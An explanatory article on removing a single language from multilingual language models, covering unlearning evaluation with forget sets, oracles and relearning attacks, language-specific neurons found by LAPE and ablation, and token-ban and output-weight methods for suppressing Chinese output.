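# Erasing one language from a multilingual language model while keeping the others

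## What does it mean to erase a language from a model?

A multilingual language model uses a single set of weights to read and write many human languages, and usually several programming languages. Language erasure is any attempt, successful or not, to make such a model lose one of these languages while keeping the others. A model may stop producing a language but still hold nearly everything it needs to produce it, and much of the research is about distinguishing this from actual loss of the language. Some developers try to erase a language because they want a smaller model, or one that stays in the user's language. Safety researchers use a language as a stand-in for knowledge they would like to remove from a model permanently.

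### From text to prediction

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Most open models use byte-pair encoding, which builds each longer token by merging two shorter ones. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 151,936 tokens of Alibaba's Qwen3 models largely by writing system. They counted 94,666 Latin tokens, 27,658 Chinese or Japanese ones, 10,355 symbols and numbers, and 19,257 for all other writing systems combined. A language with few tokens of its own needs more tokens per sentence. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) found that a Thai sentence needs about 1.5 times as many tokens as the same sentence in English with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, and 8.3 times as many with that of the older GPT-2.

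Each token has an embedding, which is its own row of numbers in a table. These rows are the input to the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Spanish from a small model with 32 attention heads and 2,048 neurons in each layer. In an ablation, researchers set some of these heads or neurons to zero, or to an average value, to see what the model loses.

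After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training repeats this over a large body of text. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) explain that the model predicts the next word at each position, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure does not assign languages to particular parts of the network, so any separation between the weights for Thai and those for English is a by-product of training.

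### Loss, perplexity and the two text samples

The error here is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. A higher loss means worse prediction. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of this loss, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. A model that spreads its probability evenly over Qwen3's vocabulary has a loss of about 11.9, the natural logarithm of 151,936, so a loss above that is worse than random guessing.

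Losses per token are only comparable between models that share a tokenizer. Singkul, who alters the tokenizer itself, therefore measures bits per character.

An erasure experiment needs a forget set, which is text in the language the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text in the languages it should keep. Researchers hold back part of each for testing, so that the score measures how well the model knows the language and not how well it has memorised passages. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used Korean as the language to lose and English as the one to keep, and tested on 500,000 unseen tokens of each.

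### Three goals and their tests

Erasing a language from a model can mean that the model no longer writes it, that the model can no longer use it at all, or that the model cannot easily recover it. Each goal needs its own test because a model can pass one and fail the next.

A model's output is enough to show whether it still writes a language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives the usual measure, which is the proportion of answers that contain any Chinese, over a set of prompts whose answers should contain none. Zhang and colleagues identify languages by script and count an answer if it has even one character from the wrong script. This method is simple but coarse. It cannot separate Spanish from English, which share an alphabet, and it penalises legitimate mixing, such as the word "Python" in a Hebrew sentence. It also doesn't measure comprehension, since a model that never writes a Chinese character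 may still translate well from Chinese.

To measure the ability itself, researchers use the loss on forget and retain text, or the score on a task such as answering questions about a passage. Erasure should raise the loss on the forget set and leave the loss on the retain set unchanged. Shilov and colleagues concede that loss is a proxy and may not match performance on real tasks. A few tokens with enormous losses could also raise the average while most of the text remains easy to predict, so they plotted the loss token by token in an experiment on biology text and found that the increase was spread widely across tokens.

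A relearning attack tests how easily an erased model can recover the language. The experimenter fine-tunes the model, which means briefly training it further on the forget set, and records how fast the ability returns. Lee and colleagues run several attacks at different learning rates and count the most successful one. The recovery speed should be compared with that of an oracle model, which is trained from scratch on the same data with the forget language filtered out. The language has been removed if the erased model needs about as much training as the oracle, and only suppressed if it needs far less.

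In their biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues applied a widely used unlearning method based on fine-tuning. The model returned to its old level after training on 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million.

A model can match the oracle's loss without having lost the forget domain, so the relearning attack has to be run separately. Lee and colleagues showed this by training a model that knew the forget domain to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both text samples until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they then ran the relearning attack on both, the copy relearned much faster. These comparisons need an oracle, which means training a second model from scratch. Lee and colleagues could do this for a model of 100 million parameters, but hardly anyone can do it for a large commercial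 model, which is why the cleanest evidence on removal comes from very small models.

### Reading a table of results

Suppose a developer wants to erase Finnish from a model but keep English and Estonian, which is closely related to Finnish. The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the number of training steps on Finnish text needed to bring the Finnish loss back to 3.1.

| Model | English loss | Estonian loss | Finnish loss | Steps to relearn Finnish |
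|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | – |
| Oracle (never saw Finnish) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 400 |
| Attempt A | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 380 |
| Attempt B | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 390 |
| Attempt C | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Attempt D | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 30 |
| Attempt E | 2.8 | 3.1 | 14.0 | 5 |

Attempt A succeeds because English is unchanged, Finnish is almost as bad as in the oracle, and relearning it takes almost as long. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts such results on a scale where 0 means "like the oracle" and 1 means "like the original". The paper applies this scale to the probability of correct answers, but it also works for losses. The score is then the erased model's loss minus the oracle's, divided by the original model's loss minus the oracle's. For Attempt A that is (5.9 − 6.0) / (3.1 − 6.0), or about 0.03.

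For languages closely related to the erased one, the oracle is a fairer comparison than the original model. The Estonian loss in Attempt A is 3.1, slightly worse than the original's 3.0, but the oracle shows the same rise, so it isn't a flaw in the method. Presumably a model with no Finnish has less to draw on for a related language. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model trained without biology articles did a little worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

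Attempt B erased Finnish but also damaged Estonian, raising its perplexity from 20 to about 134. Testing only English would not have revealed this damage.

Attempt C clearly fails, scoring 0.90 on the scale of Skow and colleagues. Attempt D matches the oracle in the three loss columns and differs only in the last, where it takes 30 steps and the oracle takes 400. This difference shows that D suppressed the language instead of erasing it.

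Attempt E has the highest Finnish loss but may be the weakest erasure. If the vocabulary is the size of Qwen3's, a loss of 14.0 is worse than guessing at random. A likely cause is that the model now gives all Finnish tokens a tiny probability but can still predict which of them are more likely to come next. Shilov and colleagues guard against such "superficially high losses" by training a small correction to the token scores after the ablation and reporting the loss with that correction. If the correction lowered Attempt E's loss to 3.5, the model would have lost little of its Finnish. Pushing the loss too high also distorts comparisons between methods, because a model that produces gibberish scores well on forgetting. Skow and colleagues therefore compare each method at its first checkpoint that closes at least 95% of the gap to the oracle in the languages used for unlearning.

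### Why anyone would want to

Which goal matters depends on the motive. AI safety researchers need removal, because they want to know whether a dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for building biological weapons, can be taken out of a model so that an attacker cannot fine-tune it back in. Erasing a language is a convenient way to practice because a failed experiment does no harm and text is easy to sort by language. Dangerous text is harder to identify. Shilov and colleagues cite a published filter for hazardous biology that was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, and only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

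A language is an imperfect stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Korean made up half of the training data in Lee and colleagues' experiment and has its own script, whereas dangerous knowledge appears in a few English sentences scattered among harmless ones. Success in erasing a language is best seen as a necessary first step toward erasing dangerous knowledge.

Chatbot developers have the more modest problem of models that sometimes switch into the wrong language in the middle of an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 and found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's responses, 2.27% of a large Qwen3 model's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's. *SASFT* (2025) reports unexpected switches into Chinese in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, most often when the answer should have been in Thai or Arabic. Developers want these models to keep their Chinese but stop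 writing it where it doesn't belong, so they only need to check the models' output.

A developer may also want to remove languages to make a model smaller. A phone that runs a model for Thai and English also stores the table rows of every other language. Singkul counts only the rows in scripts that neither language uses, and calculates that they take up a median of 4.4% of the bytes in models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% in models with more than 8 billion. In Gemma 4 E2B, they take up 1.93 gigabytes. A stricter selection can remove many more rows. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports that up to 62.5% of Llama 3's vocabulary could be removed without a noticeable drop in performance when the languages to keep are Estonian and English. This trimming doesn't change the model's layers, so the model might still handle the dropped languages if someone restored the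 rows, but that doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to save space.

### Erasing a language and erasing a fact

Most papers on "multilingual unlearning" try to remove particular facts from a model in every language, whereas language erasure tries to remove the model's ability to state any fact in one language. Results from those papers are easy to misread as results about languages. *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) defined success as forgetting the same samples in every language while retaining all other samples in every language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the same target but uses training text from only a few of the languages.

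A typical experiment uses invented people, so that facts about them cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, took a standard set of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each and translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a model on the answers, then trained it to reply to questions about a few of the authors with some form of "I don't know". Giving this reply in fluent German counts as success in their experiment, but it would be a complete failure if the goal were to erase German.

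Erasing a fact typically fails because the model can still access it in another language. Skow and colleagues tested 174 combinations of language and script and found that one common method removed practically all access to a fact in the language used for unlearning, but on average only 63.5% when both question and answer were in another language. The typical failure in erasing a language is damage to neighbouring languages, as with Estonian in the table above.

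Whether a rise in perplexity counts as damage depends on the goal. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) removed facts about two fictitious authors from an eight-billion-parameter model in one language at a time, then measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Unlearning in Farsi raised Farsi perplexity by 2.57 and the average over ten languages by 1.44. In their study, both increases are side effects to keep small. For someone trying to erase Farsi, the rise in Farsi would be very slight progress, and the rise in other languages would be damage.

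Some evidence suggests that erasing a fact and erasing a language also act on different parts of a model. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extracts the directions in weight space that encode a fact in each language, and describes a large component shared by all the languages plus a smaller remainder tied to spelling, tokenization and word forms. Erasing a fact would then require changing the shared component, while erasing a language would require changing only the remainder. The evidence for this split is mostly a two-dimensional plot of those directions, which is weak support for a claim about where a model encodes a language.

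## Where does a multilingual model keep a single language?

A multilingual model relies on both shared and language-specific neurons to handle a language such as Chinese or Spanish. Much of the network serves many languages at once, but some neurons are active mostly on text in one language. Switching these neurons off usually damages that language more than the others. They cluster near the model's output and, in some models, near its input as well.

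### Early, middle and late layers

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) ran the same 1,000 sentences in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean through Meta's LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers. They then plotted the hidden state of each sentence's last token. In the first layers, each language forms its own cluster. The clusters move together towards the middle of the model and separate again in the last layers.

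The usual interpretation is that early layers process surface features such as spelling and word forms, middle layers process meaning in a form that languages largely share, and late layers turn the result back into the words of one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found a matching pattern in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The hidden states of translations of the same text quickly become more alike over the first layers, then gradually less alike towards the output.

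The languages never merge completely. In LLaMA3-8B, Dutch and Italian stay close to English even in the first and last layers, while Japanese and Korean remain partly separate even in the middle layers. Presumably, an English-centred model therefore has less that is specific to Dutch than to Japanese, which would make Dutch harder to remove on its own.

The choice of output language seems to happen in the later layers. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer's hidden state to see which token the model would produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens of the target language, the one the model should answer in, appear mainly in layers 25 to 30, while English tokens appear early and persist. Aya Expanse, a family of models built for 23 languages, shows weak traces of the target language throughout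 its layers, with a peak near the end.

### Finding a language's neurons

Tang and colleagues introduced the standard method for finding language-specific neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). A neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes it through an activation function. LAPE counts the neuron as active on a token if the result is above zero, and measures how unevenly the neuron's activity is spread over languages.

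1. Run a large sample of each language through the model and record the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is active. This fraction is its activation probability *p* for that language. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
2. Divide each *p* by the sum of the neuron's activation probabilities over all languages. The resulting shares *q* add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ *q* ln *q*. It is zero if the neuron is active on one language only, and highest if it is equally active on all of them.
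4. Discard neurons that are rarely active in any language, keep the 1% of all neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign each of these to every language in which its activation probability exceeds a threshold. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2.

A neuron might be active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 2% of English tokens and 2% of French tokens. These probabilities sum to 0.64, so the shares are 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The Chinese share contributes about 0.06 to the entropy and the other two about 0.11 each, which gives 0.28 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). The table compares this neuron with three other invented neurons.

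| Active on Chinese, English, French | Shares | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.06, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.77 |

The neuron in the third row has the same entropy as the one in the first, although it is active on only 6% of Chinese tokens. The threshold exists to exclude such neurons. The neuron in the last row is equally active on Chinese and English, but it could still count as language-specific if more languages were compared. Tang and colleagues compared seven languages, for which the maximum entropy is 1.95, and a neuron equally active on just two of them scores about 0.69. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts such a neuron as specific to both languages.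 In the largest LLaMA-2, the method selects about 23,000 neurons and assigns them to languages 34,527 times, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron.

Researchers choose the 1% quota, so it doesn't measure how much of the model belongs to individual languages. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the quota from 1% to 5%, the number of Chinese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B went from 681 to 2,286. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. They also depend on which languages are sampled, since a neuron that is active on both Chinese and Japanese looks specific to Chinese if the sample contains no Japanese.

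### Where the neurons are, and how many

In the largest LLaMA-2, which has 80 layers, layer 2 contains about 7,000 language-specific neurons. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. BLOOM, an open model with a more balanced mix of training languages, has almost none near its input. In its 7-billion-parameter version, the first 20 of 30 layers contain 14 of the 653 Chinese-specific neurons.

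Gurgurov and colleagues extended the search to 21 languages and four newer models, and found the neurons mostly in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons are most concentrated in layers 27 and 28. They suggest that architecture or training data explains the difference from LLaMA-2. The detection method may also matter, because Tezuka and Inoue found language-specific neurons at both ends of the closely related LLaMA3-8B.

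The counts also vary by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 298 for Spanish. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, more than two thirds of the total for each, while languages written in non-Latin scripts share few with those written in the Latin alphabet. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script affects this overlap more than the structure of the language does.

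English has the fewest neurons, with 61 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the largest LLaMA-2, it has 836 and Chinese has 5,153, although 89.7% of the training data was English and only 0.13% was Chinese. A likely reason is that the model also uses its English neurons for other languages, which would give them high entropy and cause LAPE to miss them. BLOOM fits this explanation, since only a third of its training data was English and its English count, 445, is much closer to its Chinese count.

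### Switching the neurons off

To test whether these neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set the activations of one language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity on recent Wikipedia text that the models had not seen in training. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, perplexity rose most in the language whose neurons were off and changed little in the others. The pattern recurs in larger LLaMA-2 models, BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. Chinese and Japanese are an exception, because turning off either language's neurons also damages the other. About a quarter of their neurons overlap, which the researchers attribute to the languages' shared characters.

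The method for selecting neurons affects how well the damage stays confined to one language. When Tang and colleagues based LAPE on a neuron's average activation instead of how often it is active, switching off the Indonesian neurons also hurt the model's Spanish.

They then had the largest LLaMA-2 model answer open-ended questions with different neurons turned off, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores for five of the six languages they tested.

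| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

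Each language gets its lowest score when its own neurons are switched off, but this also damages other languages considerably. French drops to 2.57 without the Spanish neurons, almost as low as without its own. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish score by 1.02 points and the Vietnamese score by only 0.96. Switching off random neurons changes these scores by less than 0.2, so noise is an unlikely explanation. A developer who tried to erase Spanish this way would lose much of the model's French.

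Two other studies found similar results with different selection rules. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) picks neurons whose activation for one language is more than two standard deviations above their average. Switching these off in BLOOM significantly raised perplexity on that language and left it almost unchanged on the others. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) removes individual weights from LLaMA-2-7B instead of whole neurons. This also harmed performance in closely related languages with similar letters or sentence structure. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so language and knowledge may be partly separable.

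### Neurons that several languages share

LAPE divides neurons into language-specific ones and the rest, but many fit neither group well. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, count the languages in which a neuron's activation probability exceeds a threshold. With ten languages, they call a neuron language-specific if the count is one, language-related if it is two to nine, and general if it is ten. They also change the selection score by subtracting a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from its entropy, which favours neurons that are very active in at least one language, even if several languages share them.

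In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, non-English languages have an average of 613 language-specific neurons and 2,006 language-related neurons each. The researchers switched off neurons while the model solved school mathematics problems, and counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the language were right. Switching off both kinds of neuron for a language reduced accuracy in that language more than switching off only the language-specific ones. An ablation limited to language-specific neurons therefore misses much of what the language depends on.

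Other languages suffered little in these tests, even when all the related neurons of one language were turned off. The paper attributes this to each of the other languages sharing only some of those neurons. The result is encouraging for erasure, but it comes from short mathematical answers by two small models, both trained for mathematics. The open-ended answers in the table above showed far more damage to other languages.

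The neuron counts per layer also complicate the three-stage picture. Specific and related neurons peak in the early layers, nearly vanish in the middle, and peak again shortly before the output. General neurons are most numerous in the last layer, which the paper treats as a fourth stage. Its tentative explanation is that all languages draw on one vocabulary there.

Further training also changes the division between specific and shared neurons. In the same study, the model was trained to bring its reasoning in Chinese and German closer to its reasoning in English. On average, the two languages lost 37 specific neurons and gained 232 related ones, and languages left out of the training changed in much the same way. Training that improves a model's multilingual reasoning may therefore make its languages harder to separate.

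### Neurons that move text between languages

Tezuka and Inoue asked what language-specific neurons do. Each neuron in a feed-forward network has a value vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. The network multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the hidden state, moving it in a particular direction. Tezuka and Inoue looked for "transfer neurons", which move the hidden state from one language's cluster into the shared space or from the shared space to a language's cluster.

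They first averaged hidden states to find the centre of each language's cluster and the centre of the shared space. They then took the hidden state just before the feed-forward network, added a single neuron's contribution, and measured how much closer the result was to the target centre. A neuron's score is this change averaged over many sentences. They searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move hidden states toward the shared space (the paper's Type-1) and layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them toward a language's cluster (Type-2).

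Switching off the top 1,000 inward neurons, about 0.2% of all neurons in LLaMA3-8B, largely prevented the languages from merging. In the middle layers, a Japanese sentence was then hardly more similar to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence. The model also did worse on factual questions, which were selected because it had originally answered them with an F1 score above 0.5 (F1 measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one).

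| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Most inward neurons are not language-specific. Tezuka and Inoue measured how well a neuron's activation distinguishes one language from the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The inward neurons for Italian and Dutch average only 0.03, and the two languages share about 860 of their 1,000 inward neurons. Outward neurons are more closely tied to a language, with averages between 0.16 and 0.25, and between 0.19 and 0.40 for the top 100. Tezuka and Inoue think it highly likely that some of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies are outward transfer neurons. If so, switching those off would impair the model's writing in a language much more than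 its understanding.

### A core that every language needs

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, compared the weights that English, Chinese and French share with those that matter mostly for one of them. For each of six models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, they fine-tuned one copy per language on literary works. They measured a weight's importance for a language by multiplying its size by the sum of its gradients during this training, ignoring signs. A gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight.

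The shared core is the 1% of weights with the highest total importance across Chinese, English and French, chosen separately within each layer and component. To find the weights specific to Chinese, the researchers ranked all weights by importance in each language, then subtracted the higher of each weight's English and French percentiles from its Chinese percentile. A weight at the 90th percentile for Chinese, the 40th for English and the 55th for French would score 35. The top 1% by this score form the Chinese-specific set.

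Setting the core weights of Qwen2.5-7B to zero raised its perplexity on English text from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75, about 25 times the perplexity of guessing uniformly over a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's. The three languages' clusters in the last layer also merged. Removing language-specific weights did much less damage. The clusters stayed separate, and the paper describes the loss of language ability as more selective, although it gives no perplexity figures for these cases.

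The study mainly aimed to predict brain activity from the models' hidden states. Its 112 participants had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language while a scanner recorded their brains. Removing the core reduced prediction accuracy by about 60%. Removing the weights specific to one language reduced it most for native speakers of that language. These results support the division into shared and specific parts, but they are only indirect evidence about whether the model can still read or write the language.

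It is also unclear whether the core has anything to do with language in particular. The paper acknowledges that removing it may simply break the model. Its importance score favours large weights, and the method in an earlier study, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), probably does too. That study fine-tuned LLaMA on six languages and defined the core as the weights that changed least relative to their original values, and the same change is a smaller fraction of a large weight. Both studies may therefore have found weights that the network needs for any task. Either way, removing those weights destroys every language at once.

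### Steering with language neurons

Another way to test what language neurons do is to switch them on. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the desired language's neurons to their average value for that language. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the share of Chinese questions answered in Chinese rose from 87% to 99%. Answer quality stayed about the same or improved.

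Gurgurov and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to answer in a different language from the question. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages. They set the question language's neurons to zero and added the target language's average activations to that language's neurons. With a quota of 5%, the model answered in the target language 55.4% of the time, compared with 43.3% when they didn't zero the question language's neurons. The method worked best for languages that are probably common in the training data, such as German, Japanese and Chinese.

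They also switched off the neurons for several languages, one language after another, and asked the model 70 questions in English. Without its English neurons, Llama-3.1-8B replied in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. When they switched off the French neurons as well, the replies shifted mainly to Russian. After they had also switched off German, Russian, Arabic and the other Romance languages, the model replied in Thai, Vietnamese or Chinese, though some answers were still in English, Spanish and French throughout.

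The researchers had to set the neurons to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo to produce these fallbacks, because setting them to zero was not enough. Zeroing a neuron only removes its contribution, while a negative value subtracts its value vector and so pushes the hidden state away from the language. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be steered away from English, but suggests that the model could still write English without those neurons.

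### Does damage show where a language is stored?

If switching off certain neurons hurts Chinese most, then Chinese depends on those neurons but is not necessarily stored in them. For example, switching off the inward transfer neurons for Italian removed most of the model's ability to answer Italian questions, yet these neurons respond to Italian hardly more than to other languages, and most of them are also on the Dutch list. To find out whether they are specific to Italian, a researcher would have to measure the damage to every other language as well.

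Selective damage can also be misleading, because a neuron may matter for only one step in using a language. Tang and colleagues turned off the neurons for Simplified Chinese in the largest LLaMA-2, then prompted it in Simplified Chinese to imagine standing on the summit of Everest and describe its feelings and the view. The model replied as an excited climber, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. It could evidently still interpret the question and had lost only part of its ability to answer in the right form. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that some of these neurons work on output.

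An ablation also tests the model only as it currently runs. Other neurons may be able to perform the same function, either immediately or after a little training, and the persistence of English in the fallback experiment suggests that they sometimes can. Tang and colleagues did not retrain their models after switching the neurons off, so their results cannot show whether the language was removed or only suppressed. Testing this would require a relearning attack and a comparison with a model that had never learned the language.

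A model can also know a language without storing it separately. When Zhang, Lai and colleagues switched off the English neurons their method had found, the model's English hardly changed, because English relies on parts of the model that the other languages also use. The method that looks most promising for erasing Chinese would therefore find almost nothing to switch off for English.

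## Can a language be blocked without retraining the model?

A developer can stop a model from writing Chinese characters with a few lines of code and no training. Blocking the language itself is much harder. Most methods act only on the last step, where the model turns its scores into a next token, so the model still understands Chinese and can often write it in Latin letters. Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection, both from 2025, act on the neurons inside the model but don't change its weights.

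### Banning tokens

Setting a token's score to minus infinity before the softmax function converts scores into probabilities makes the token's probability exactly zero. Silva (2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B in *Force Qwen not to use Chinese*. A search of the vocabulary found 26,071 tokens with at least one Chinese character, 17.2% of the total. Asked to translate "I love China" into Chinese, the model answered 我爱中国 without the ban and "I love China." with it.

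Silva also banned 1,457 tokens that contain incomplete characters. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and some of Qwen's tokens hold only one or two of them, so a model without its whole-character tokens could still assemble characters from these fragments. *CHERRY* (2026), a paper on a small language model, describes a test that allowed only Latin-script tokens and tokens for character fragments. On a Korean prompt, the model's output fell from 46 Korean characters to 9, and the paper attributes the remaining 9 to the fragments.

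Banning every fragment closes this gap, but it probably also blocks emoji and rare characters that the tokenizer builds from the same fragments. Zhang and colleagues found a more precise way to sort the fragments. The first two bytes of a three-byte character narrow it to 64 possibilities. If those bytes are E4 and BD in hexadecimal, the character is between U+4F40 and U+4F7F in Unicode, the standard that numbers all characters, and everything in that range is Chinese.

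This kind of ban blocks a script rather than a language. Chinese and Japanese share thousands of Unicode characters, so Silva's ban would leave Japanese with little more than its phonetic characters. The ban also lets through pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. *CHERRY* acknowledges that script masking does not address transliterated text.

Banning a script from a model's output doesn't affect how the model reads. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles to three models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They allowed only chosen scripts while the models reasoned, but let them write the final answer freely. On Hindi puzzles, restricting the reasoning to Latin letters raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, so the models could evidently understand Hindi without writing it. Restricting the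 reasoning to Hindi's own script gave the worst results.

A ban can also reduce accuracy. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba that mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese mathematics problems. When they banned English from these answers, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same ban helped on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts, so banning Chinese from those answers would presumably matter less.

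### Scaling down the output weights

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, make Chinese tokens less likely instead of impossible. They edit the output layer once, before the model runs. This layer stores a list of weights for each token, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying the list with the hidden state. The method has three steps:

1. Give every token with a character between U+4E00 and U+9FFF, the main Chinese range, a risk score of 1. This covers 26,153 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary.
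2. Combine each fragment with randomly chosen tokens and count how often a Chinese character results. A fragment that forms one in 12 of 100 combinations gets a risk score of 0.12. All other tokens get 0.
3. Multiply each token's weights by a factor *S* = 1 − (1 − *m*) · log(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / log *k*, where *r* is the risk score, *m* the smallest factor allowed, and *k* a setting that controls how strongly the method penalises low risks.

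With the recommended values, *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the factor is 0.5 for whole Chinese characters and 0.84 for the fragment with a risk of 0.12. Raising *k* to 1,000 lowers the fragment's factor to 0.65.

Halving a score has a large effect because softmax is exponential. If a Chinese token scores 20 and the top English token scores 18, the Chinese token is about seven times as likely. Halving its score to 10 makes it about 3,000 times less likely than the English token. Halving a negative score would raise it and make the token more likely, but Ji and colleagues found that Chinese tokens overwhelmingly have positive scores.

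They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with 1,000 Korean prompts that asked for the Chinese translation of a word such as "refrigerator". A suppression score of 1 means no Chinese appeared. The accuracy columns come from multiple-choice questions in Korean.

| Smallest factor *m* | Suppression score | Accuracy, computer science | Accuracy, industrial engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original model) | 0.190 | 0.715 | 0.385 |
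| 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.710 | 0.395 |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.710 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.710 | 0.395 |

The paper describes this as a reduction of over 95% in unintended Chinese, but these prompts explicitly asked for Chinese. On free-form answers to Korean exam questions, the original model already scored at least 0.99, so there was little unintended Chinese to remove. The stable accuracy shows that the model kept its ability in Korean, but it doesn't measure how well the model still understands Chinese. The edit shouldn't affect that understanding in a model with separate input and output tables. Many small models use one table for both, so a developer would have to separate the two first.

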